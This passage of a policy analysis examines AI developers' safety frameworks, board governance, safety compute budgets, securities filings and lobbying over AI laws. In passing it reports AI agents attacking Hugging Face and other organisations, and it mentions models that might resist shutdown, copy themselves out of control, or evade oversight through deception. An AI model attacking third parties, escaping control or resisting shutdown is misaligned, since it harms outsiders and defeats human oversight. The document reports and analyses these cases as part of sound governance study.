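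| OpenAI | April 2025 | Does not release a model rated High; halts development of one rated Critical |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | May put release or further development on hold |
| Meta | February 2025 | Does not release a model at its "high" level; stops development at "critical" |
| xAI | August 2025 | Sets numerical limits for release; may shut down a system in an emergency |

OpenAI and Meta made the firmest written promises, because both said they would stop work on a sufficiently dangerous model even if they had no plan to sell it. OpenAI nevertheless began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after confirming the model's Critical rating. OpenAI can argue that it had the necessary safeguards, given the August pause and the limits on Astra's hacking abilities.

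Outsiders can't check that argument, because OpenAI never specified how reliable a safeguard had to be. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considered the 2025 version clearer than the previous one, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" without a required level of assurance. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced that it would rewrite its rules.

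A safety commitment can include a numerical limit and still be lenient. xAI's 2025 written commitments set a limit on lying using MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A model could lie in just under half of the cases and still pass.

### How competitors became an exception

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its key promises if other developers did not make similar ones. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, it said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

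In April 2025, OpenAI added its own exception, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind had gone further two months earlier by making some of its measures depend on other developers adopting them, without making clear which ones it would carry out alone. Meta's framework has a subtler exception. It covers only dangers that Meta's model would "uniquely" enable, which may exclude abilities that a rival already offers.

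Each exception is reasonable by itself. If anyone can already get help with a virus from one company's model, withholding a second model may protect very few people. But together, the exceptions make every promise depend on the least careful developer. One reckless release could free several companies from their requirements, and each could then cite the others as justification.

Anthropic nevertheless kept its main promise until 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

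Anthropic's reason was that one company's pause might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic was applying the reasoning in the race models to itself. It acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise before a careless rival had forced it to choose.

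### What Anthropic still promises

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. It does promise to delay development and release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model.

In one case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument. It must then match their precautions, delaying if necessary. Tying caution to a lead fits Armstrong and colleagues' model.

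Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell whether a rival is careless. That may be the most common situation, given how quickly the leading models overtake one another. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't have to pause.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power in a year and also become three times as efficient, which gives 9 times as much "effective" computing power. At double the speed, two such years of progress fit into one, which gives 9 × 9, or 81 times as much.

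METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed covered only well-specified tasks, so it isn't directly comparable to this threshold, though the two sound similar. Anthropic's test compares progress in overall AI capabilities with the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI.

Critics worried more about trust than about the definitions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises that other people relied on, and that this would make future agreements between developers and governments harder. He also thanked the company for announcing the change in advance. In a second post about the policy, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the new version and was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises, thinks such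 specific commitments were a mistake.

Anthropic's actions over the next nine months partly support Karnofsky. The company restricted Mythos Preview although its framework didn't require it to, and Amodei presented the November training delay as voluntary. The weaker text didn't prevent Anthropic from being cautious. But the company can reverse voluntary steps at any time, and its rivals and the public can't base plans on them as they could on a promise they trusted.

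### Smaller amendments

Anthropic has also changed less prominent rules when they were about to apply. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its security standard, which no longer required it to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic reasoned that criminals were more likely to trick the public model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. Both claims may be right, but an outsider can't tell whether this reasoning or the approaching launch prompted the change.

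Two months before that, Anthropic had dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It considered the rule unnecessarily complex, because dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups. Under the old promise, the company would have had to decide what counted as the next level of danger before it had a model at that level to sell.

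The amendments after February 2026 strengthened oversight in some ways and weakened it in others. In April Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body described below, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The company now publishes these reports every three to six months. In July it stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited its growth and the need to protect very sensitive information. The change means fewer people could notice a misleading omission.

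Anthropic has also started publishing a list of safety goals, which it grades itself. In February it aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method for getting round its biological and chemical weapons filters that was at least as good as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished in October, after comparing an automated system with the results of outside testing between April and September. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, but it had published the goal and deadline beforehand, with only "moderate confidence" of success, so a missed target would have been visible.

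According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic plans to have a policy framework on how fast AI research should go by January 15, 2027, alongside the existing rules about individual models.

### What graders can see

Several groups have graded companies on their promises. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues published scores for companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. They applied a detailed rubric to what each company had disclosed, so the scores measure whether a company had shown that it kept its commitments, which is easier to establish than whether it had kept them. Companies scored especially badly on protecting model weights, but that result is hard to interpret because a company with excellent security may decline to describe it.

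At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The first promise is far easier to track than the second, because anyone can see whether a framework has been published. xAI had published only a draft by the Paris summit, and promised to finalise it within three months. It took six months, and launched Grok 4 in the meantime. The second promise made no exception for cases where competitors are careless, so the exceptions that developers have since written into their frameworks are difficult to reconcile with it.

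The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has a wider scope. Outside experts use public information and companies' answers to a questionnaire to grade each company in areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful systems. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its choice of questions isn't neutral, although the experts give the grades. A grade reflects openness as well as safety, because companies that answer fully give the experts more to credit.

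Graders can read a framework and see whether a report is late, but they have to guess how hard a company tried to find dangerous abilities, whether staff objected, and what an unreleased model can do. They can miss problems like those Anthropic found when it reviewed its first year under its own framework. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Testing a model without these techniques may make it appear safer than it is.

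Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then relaxed some of the rules involved, for example by allowing six months between rounds of tests instead of three, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, since outsiders probably couldn't have discovered the weak testing. But a company that can rewrite a rule after failing to meet it will usually appear to comply.

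The current policy provides for an outside review of compliance about once a year, which covers procedures but not outcomes. The embedded evaluators who have begun work at Anthropic could see much more. The White House Accord of September 2026 encourages similar arrangements elsewhere.

Legislators have made some of these documents more than voluntary. GovAI credits the frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Counting kept promises would miss this effect. But developers can limit which of their commitments regulators can enforce. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy, and OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. OpenAI says some of its internal practices under the Preparedness Framework go beyond what the law requires, which suggests that a regulator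 could not force it to keep them.

### When prevention fails

Even a company that follows its framework perfectly may have no plan for an accident that involves other organisations. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and neglected planning a joint response in case prevention fails. Even if each of 100 launches had only a 1% chance of a serious failure, independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

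One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself. Existing frameworks don't specify who would respond, or what the company would tell its rivals, cloud providers and the government. The attack on Hugging Face raised similar questions on a smaller scale, because OpenAI didn't publicly identify its agents as the attackers until five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

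Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority could compare the plans and find, for instance, that two companies were each waiting for the other to act first. To discourage empty promises, companies might post bonds they would lose if they failed to act.

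Mengesha draws on experiments in which people must contribute money to avert a shared climate disaster. Cooperation collapses when players don't know how much is needed, even if all of them want to cooperate. Developers likewise disagree about how much risk is intolerable and don't know how their rivals would respond. But Mengesha expects them to resist precise plans, because vagueness helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. He also says existing policies firmly promise to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, which is no longer accurate for Anthropic.

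### Who could overrule a chief executive

A framework constrains a chief executive much more if someone else can enforce it. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust partly for this purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security and no financial interest in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, a majority.

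Anthropic's 2026 prospectus describes a more complicated arrangement. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust directly elects three of the seven directors and shareholders elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee.

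If the board decides by simple majority, dismissing Dario Amodei would take four votes, and the Trust can fill only three seats without the committee's consent. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes in general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use that block. The other six could therefore outvote Amodei, which makes him more vulnerable to them than to the trustees or the public shareholders.

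Anthropic has been open about this limit. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the Trust could not remove the chief executive. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that the company's general counsel assured worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. The limit that reassured them also makes the Trust a weaker check. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised on the Trust's design, still thought a similar crisis was possible.

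Under the safety policy, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from other developers' models. This requirement applies in many of the situations that the old promise to pause had covered. However, the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy. The trustees have used their power to elect directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. They are not publicly known to have removed a director or refused to approve a report.

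OpenAI's non-profit foundation has more direct power. It appoints the directors of the business, and its safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever done so. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is not clearly an example, because the company attributed the decision to concerns raised by its researchers. Most of the foundation's directors have also sat on the board of the business, which makes either board less likely to overrule the other. Altman's brief dismissal is still the best-known use of a board's power at a frontier developer.

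At Meta and SpaceXAI, the founder both runs the company and holds the power to overrule its leadership. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, concentrated power in Musk when it went public. For years, Meta resisted shareholders' attempts to raise child safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

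## Safety budgets, securities filings and lobbying over state laws

Keeping a safety promise takes researchers and computing time that a company could use to improve its products. So a company's spending should be a better guide to its priorities than its charter, if outsiders can tell which spending is for safety.

### What counts as safety spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and the equipment inside them. There is no comparable total for safety. The most useful figure comes from Anthropic's review of its compute use during one week in July 2026. About 6% of the compute for AI research went to safety work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves.

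Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. But Anthropic classified the compute itself, and one week may not be typical. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also says the company would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow down, which suggests that competition is keeping the safety share lower than it would otherwise be.

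The sorting is difficult because most safety work has more than one use. Anthropic screens every action of the roughly 30,000 AI agents on its main internal platform, which could stop an agent from attacking a stranger or from deleting Anthropic's own files. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)), so some alignment research is also product development. A developer that counted all its security, monitoring and refusal training as safety could report a much larger safety share without changing its work.

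Converting Anthropic's 6% into dollars takes some guesswork. The company spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites one frontier developer's accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers. If Anthropic spent 73% of its $9 billion on research, and 6% of that on safety, it spent about $390 million on safety compute in six months, not counting salaries.

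If the five largest developers each spent at that rate, together they would spend about $4 billion a year, a little over 0.5% of $725 billion. The comparison is rough, since the larger figure covers chips that will last for years and often do other work. Still, spending on safety compute would have to be nearly 20 times this estimate to reach a tenth of the total.

With a fixed number of chips, a developer can give safety more compute only by taking it from research or from customers. If it uses 73 of every 100 chips for research and 27 for customers, moving five to safety would cut the compute for research by about 7%, or the compute for customers by about 19%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models this choice and finds that taking the chips from research is the better option when research uses more than about 64% of the total. If that is right, a developer that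 wants to do much more safety research should expect to slow its capability research, and an executive who promises more of both is probably relying on new chips.

Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. The 100 or more people it is moving to safety and security are about 2% of its workforce, though a larger share of its researchers. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. Many of those articles concern ordinary reliability rather than catastrophe, and some of the companies' most relevant work never appears in a journal.

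### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, the largest specific promise of safety resources by any developer.

*Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The sources were describing events rather than guessing at motives, and their account fits Leike's public complaint when he resigned that month. OpenAI broke up the team less than a year into its four-year programme and has not published how much compute it received.

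According to *Fortune*'s sources, OpenAI's leadership never made clear whether it had promised the team a fixed amount of compute each year or a single amount spread over four years. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its supply then tripled every year. If it set aside 20 units each year, the team's share would fall from 20% in the first year to 6.7%, 2.2% and finally 0.7%. If it set aside 20 units in total, the team would get only five a year.

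Either way, the promise would have become easier to keep every year. It was hardest to keep at the start, when ChatGPT's popularity had left OpenAI short of chips, and the team didn't get the promised compute then. An executive could reasonably have thought that the chips would do more good in a popular product, but in that case safety carried much less weight in the decision than OpenAI had announced. Anthropic's 6% doesn't mean that it devotes less to safety than OpenAI promised, because the 6% is a share of one week's research and OpenAI's 20% was a share of a fixed stock of compute.

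### Warnings to shareholders

Companies that sell shares to the American public have to tell investors about their main risks, and investors can sue if a description is false or leaves out something important. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning". In a random sample of 385 matches checked by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI.

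The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% to 43% over the period. In 2024, 26% of companies listed AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business. The researchers also read 444 sentences from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed technology firms. Legal trouble and competition were the most common risks. Cyberattacks, fraud and technical failures were getting more attention, but many warnings were generic or gave few details about what the company was doing to address the risk.

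A warning about AI in a securities filing is weak evidence that executives are concerned, because lawyers can add one to protect the company from lawsuits even if the executives never think about the subject again. Companies may also understate their risks, so the lack of a warning isn't good evidence of safety. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies played down climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators pressed them to say more.

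### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 pages in the filing by SpaceX, which owns a rival developer (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic specifically warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down. David Hsu, a Wharton professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

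The length of the warnings is poor evidence that Anthropic puts safety first. Its models had broken into three organisations that year, so any competent lawyer would have wanted to warn shareholders that worse might happen. Anthropic's statements about money are more informative. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reviewed a draft in which the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns on it uncertain. Anthropic described dividing limited funds between compute, expensive researchers and safety, but did not disclose its spending on safety research. It also told investors that frequent, overlapping releases were "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

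Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so money doesn't seem to be limiting its safety research. But it can't quickly hire more experienced researchers, and chips it uses for safety are unavailable for the next model.

thezvi draws two further conclusions from the prospectus. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators by itself, but would otherwise slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Its business plan also depends on using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Those are the words of a company that takes the race as given. On the first point, however, Anthropic did more than its prospectus implied, since it had already chosen to delay its next training run without its rivals.

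This may be because the audience was different. In speeches and essays, Anthropic has reasons to exaggerate how much it would sacrifice for safety. In a prospectus it has reason to understate this, because investors might pay less for shares in a company eager to give up revenue. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices. If so, the prospectus is a poor guide to the most Anthropic would give up, but Anthropic's admissions there that safety could cost shareholders money deserve more trust than the same claims in an essay.

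The term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of advanced AI for humanity's benefit, appears 42 times, but Anthropic offered no assurance that it would achieve this purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public goal against shareholders' profits. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, uses Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. He says an ordinary board that distrusted Musk would still have had to accept his very high offer, whereas the board of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effects on others. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* also quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The legal form lets Anthropic's directors put safety first and gives them wide freedom to decide what that means.

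The founders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth, which makes personal luxury a less likely motive for racing. They still have a reason to want the share price to rise, because they could then give more.

Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers also make caution more expensive, because much of the money is due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. It has committed roughly $500 billion to chips and data centres, depending on what one counts. The agreements with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Six weeks of those payments come to about $4.3 billion, though a delay in training wouldn't waste all of it.

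Investors' reactions to safety news have been hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 issue price in the week before Amodei announced the training delay (Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*), and purchases by index funds obscured why they rose on the day of the announcement. The reaction was clearer in other companies' shares. Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own where it could, partly for security, and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. Some investors evidently saw the security measure as a competitive threat to software companies.

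OpenAI decided not to list in 2026, so investors have no public prospectus from it to compare with Anthropic's.

### California's SB 1047

A company can support regulation in general and still oppose every bill that would bind it. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, was the first serious American test of whether AI companies would accept binding rules. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and needed more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up a training run. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill aimed to prevent harms such as mass casualties and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage.

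In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. It wanted the state to punish companies that caused a catastrophe but have much less power to enforce rules beforehand, and it opposed a proposed state agency for frontier models. In August legislators dropped the agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

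OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even after the changes, arguing that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California and that Congress should handle the subject. Google and Meta also opposed it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading developers supported it, as did Musk, whose own company it would have covered. OpenAI's position is hard to reconcile with Altman's request to the Senate a year earlier for federal licences, which would have been much stricter. It is reasonable to prefer one national rule, but Congress was nowhere near passing a licensing law, so asking for one carried little risk for OpenAI, whereas SB 1047 needed only the governor's signature to become law.

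Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models according to their size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His objection to the size threshold was a reason to write a broader law, which the companies would have liked even less, so it is hard to tell how much that objection mattered to him compared with the industry's importance to the state.

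In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was cautious in this period because nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew exactly how the risks would appear or how to test for them. An early law, he argued, might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic decided to press for transparency first. This is plausible, but a company that found binding rules inconvenient would also have preferred transparency.

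### The transparency laws

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report emphasised disclosure. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach. It requires the largest developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill in early September 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

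OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking that California treat companies as complying with its rules if they already followed certain federal or European ones. It also used its lawsuit with Musk to demand documents from Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who later challenged Amodei. Calvin's organisation was campaigning for SB 53 at the time. He said a sheriff's deputy delivered the demand to his home, and he accused OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the episode did not seem great, and said he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

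SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, an average of $1 million every 16 minutes, so supporting the law was not much of a financial sacrifice. The reporting duty could hurt a company more than any fine, because it can require the company to tell the state about an accident it would rather hide.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic worried that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million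 and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result. Amodei now lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass, along with SB 53 and SB 315, an Illinois transparency bill from early 2026.

California dropped its audit requirement, and New York dropped the only provision that could have kept a model off the market. Developers' support grew as the laws became easier to comply with, so their endorsements are weak evidence that they would accept a law that could stop them.

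Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries if private bodies authorised by the state certified their AI models. The bill stalled in a committee that year. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei accepts private evaluators licensed by the government, an idea similar to the one in SB 813. But he has since rejected the legal defence, even though Anthropic would have been among the first companies to benefit from one.

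### Federal pre-emption and election money

Congress can block such state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's tax bill. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in *The New York Times*, and warned that the country might end up with neither state laws nor a national policy (Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*). He wanted Congress to require developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks. His own company, Anthropic, already did something like this voluntarily, as did OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but he argued that their incentive to be open might change as models became more powerful (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*).

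OpenAI had taken a different position that March, when it asked the White House to protect developers from state laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ten-year ban from the tax bill, but the argument then continued in election campaigns.

Leading the Future, a political committee that favours one national framework over separate state laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Meta prepared to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

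Both sides spent money on the congressional race of Alex Bores, the New York state assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future chose him as its first target. By late February it had spent about $1.1 million against him, and a committee linked to Public First Action had spent about $450,000 in his favour. Those amounts are small compared with the committees' funds, but a well-publicised attack on one sponsor may discourage other legislators from proposing such laws.

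Brockman's political spending is hard to reconcile with his public statements. In November 2026 he and Altman called for limits on how capable AI becomes, yet he had funded the campaign against the legislator who wrote a fairly mild transparency law. The two positions are consistent if he objects only to states making the rules. But someone who holds that view and worries about catastrophe could be expected to push equally hard for a federal law, and his essay with Altman gave governments no specific role.

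Anthropic's donation equaled about five hours of its average revenue in the first half of the year, so the financial sacrifice was small. The political risk was larger, since Trump wanted to stop states from regulating AI and the federal government was an Anthropic customer. The donation also bought influence over rules that would bind Anthropic's competitors. It is stronger evidence than an essay would be that Anthropic wants regulation, but it can't show whether safety is the main reason.

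### Amodei's requests to Congress

In November 2026, Amodei asked Congress for much more than transparency, including audits, embedded evaluators and the wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successors. The responsible agency could extend that wait. He wants developers to assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model, start using it internally or release it, and to disclose serious incidents. His plan would let the authorities block a model if its safeguards did not meet the standard for its abilities.

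InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter. Large companies usually prefer one national rule because it is cheaper to follow than many state laws. But differing state laws are even harder to follow for a company with fewer lawyers, so this request isn't purely against Anthropic's interest.

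Amodei's requests about China would require Anthropic to give up much less. He backed three bills that would track exported chips more closely, tighten limits on sales of chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. OpenAI supports them too, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Nvidia would lose the sales, while Anthropic already refuses to sell to companies based in China and would face weaker competitors. Amodei argues that a bigger American lead would give developers time to be careful, which is consistent with the race models, but a company with no interest in safety would also have good reason to support the bills.

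Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that some of Amodei's critics in Silicon Valley believe he wants to shut out the competition. The thresholds in Anthropic's June 2026 legislative proposal are a way to test this. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Their duties would include publishing a risk report at least every six months.

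If following the rules cost $25 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic, which had revenue of about $35 billion in the 12 months to September, would spend 0.07% of its revenue on compliance. A company whose revenue had just passed $500 million would spend 5%, and a start-up below the thresholds would pay nothing. The rules would therefore put the most pressure on medium-sized challengers, which are also the companies most likely to skimp on safety to catch up, if Armstrong and colleagues are right. This burden could protect Anthropic's market share as well as the public.

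The waiting period, by contrast, would probably hurt the leading developers most. A smaller rival whose new model only matched existing ones might not have to wait at all. If a new model made research 50% faster, a developer that couldn't use it for 60 to 90 days would lose 30 to 45 days of progress each time. Anthropic told investors that its business depends on AI that helps to build AI, so it was asking Congress to slow the activity it considers most important. Anthropic would lose less if OpenAI and Google had to wait too, and it has so far made itself wait only 14 days.

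Endorsing a law also has a higher expected cost when the law is more likely to pass. If a rule would cost a company $5 billion and has a 1% chance of becoming law, the expected cost of endorsing it is only $50 million, even if the endorsement decides the outcome. At a 40% chance, the expected cost could be $2 billion. Altman's 2023 request for licences was close to the 1% case. The Business Times reports that the Democrats' sweeping victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely, so Amodei's requests are moving towards the 40% case. If a bill containing the 60-to-90-day wait nears a vote, Anthropic will have to decide whether to lobby for that clause or let it be dropped, as California's audits were.

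## What the United States federal government has done

Federal officials have done more about AI than the president's talk of a "hoax" suggests. Amodei wants Congress to let public agencies block dangerous models, but the Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 without such a law. Most federal measures deal with misuse by criminals or foreign states, and few deal with loss of control. A government can take misuse very seriously and still dismiss loss of control, partly because misuse involves an enemy and governments already have agencies for dealing with enemies.

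### Biden's order and its repeal

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. This threshold was about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4, so probably no model that existed when Biden signed the order exceeded it. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them to the government.

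The 2023 order defined dangerous models to include those that could help amateurs with weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. So, at least on paper, the federal government treated loss of control as seriously as misuse.

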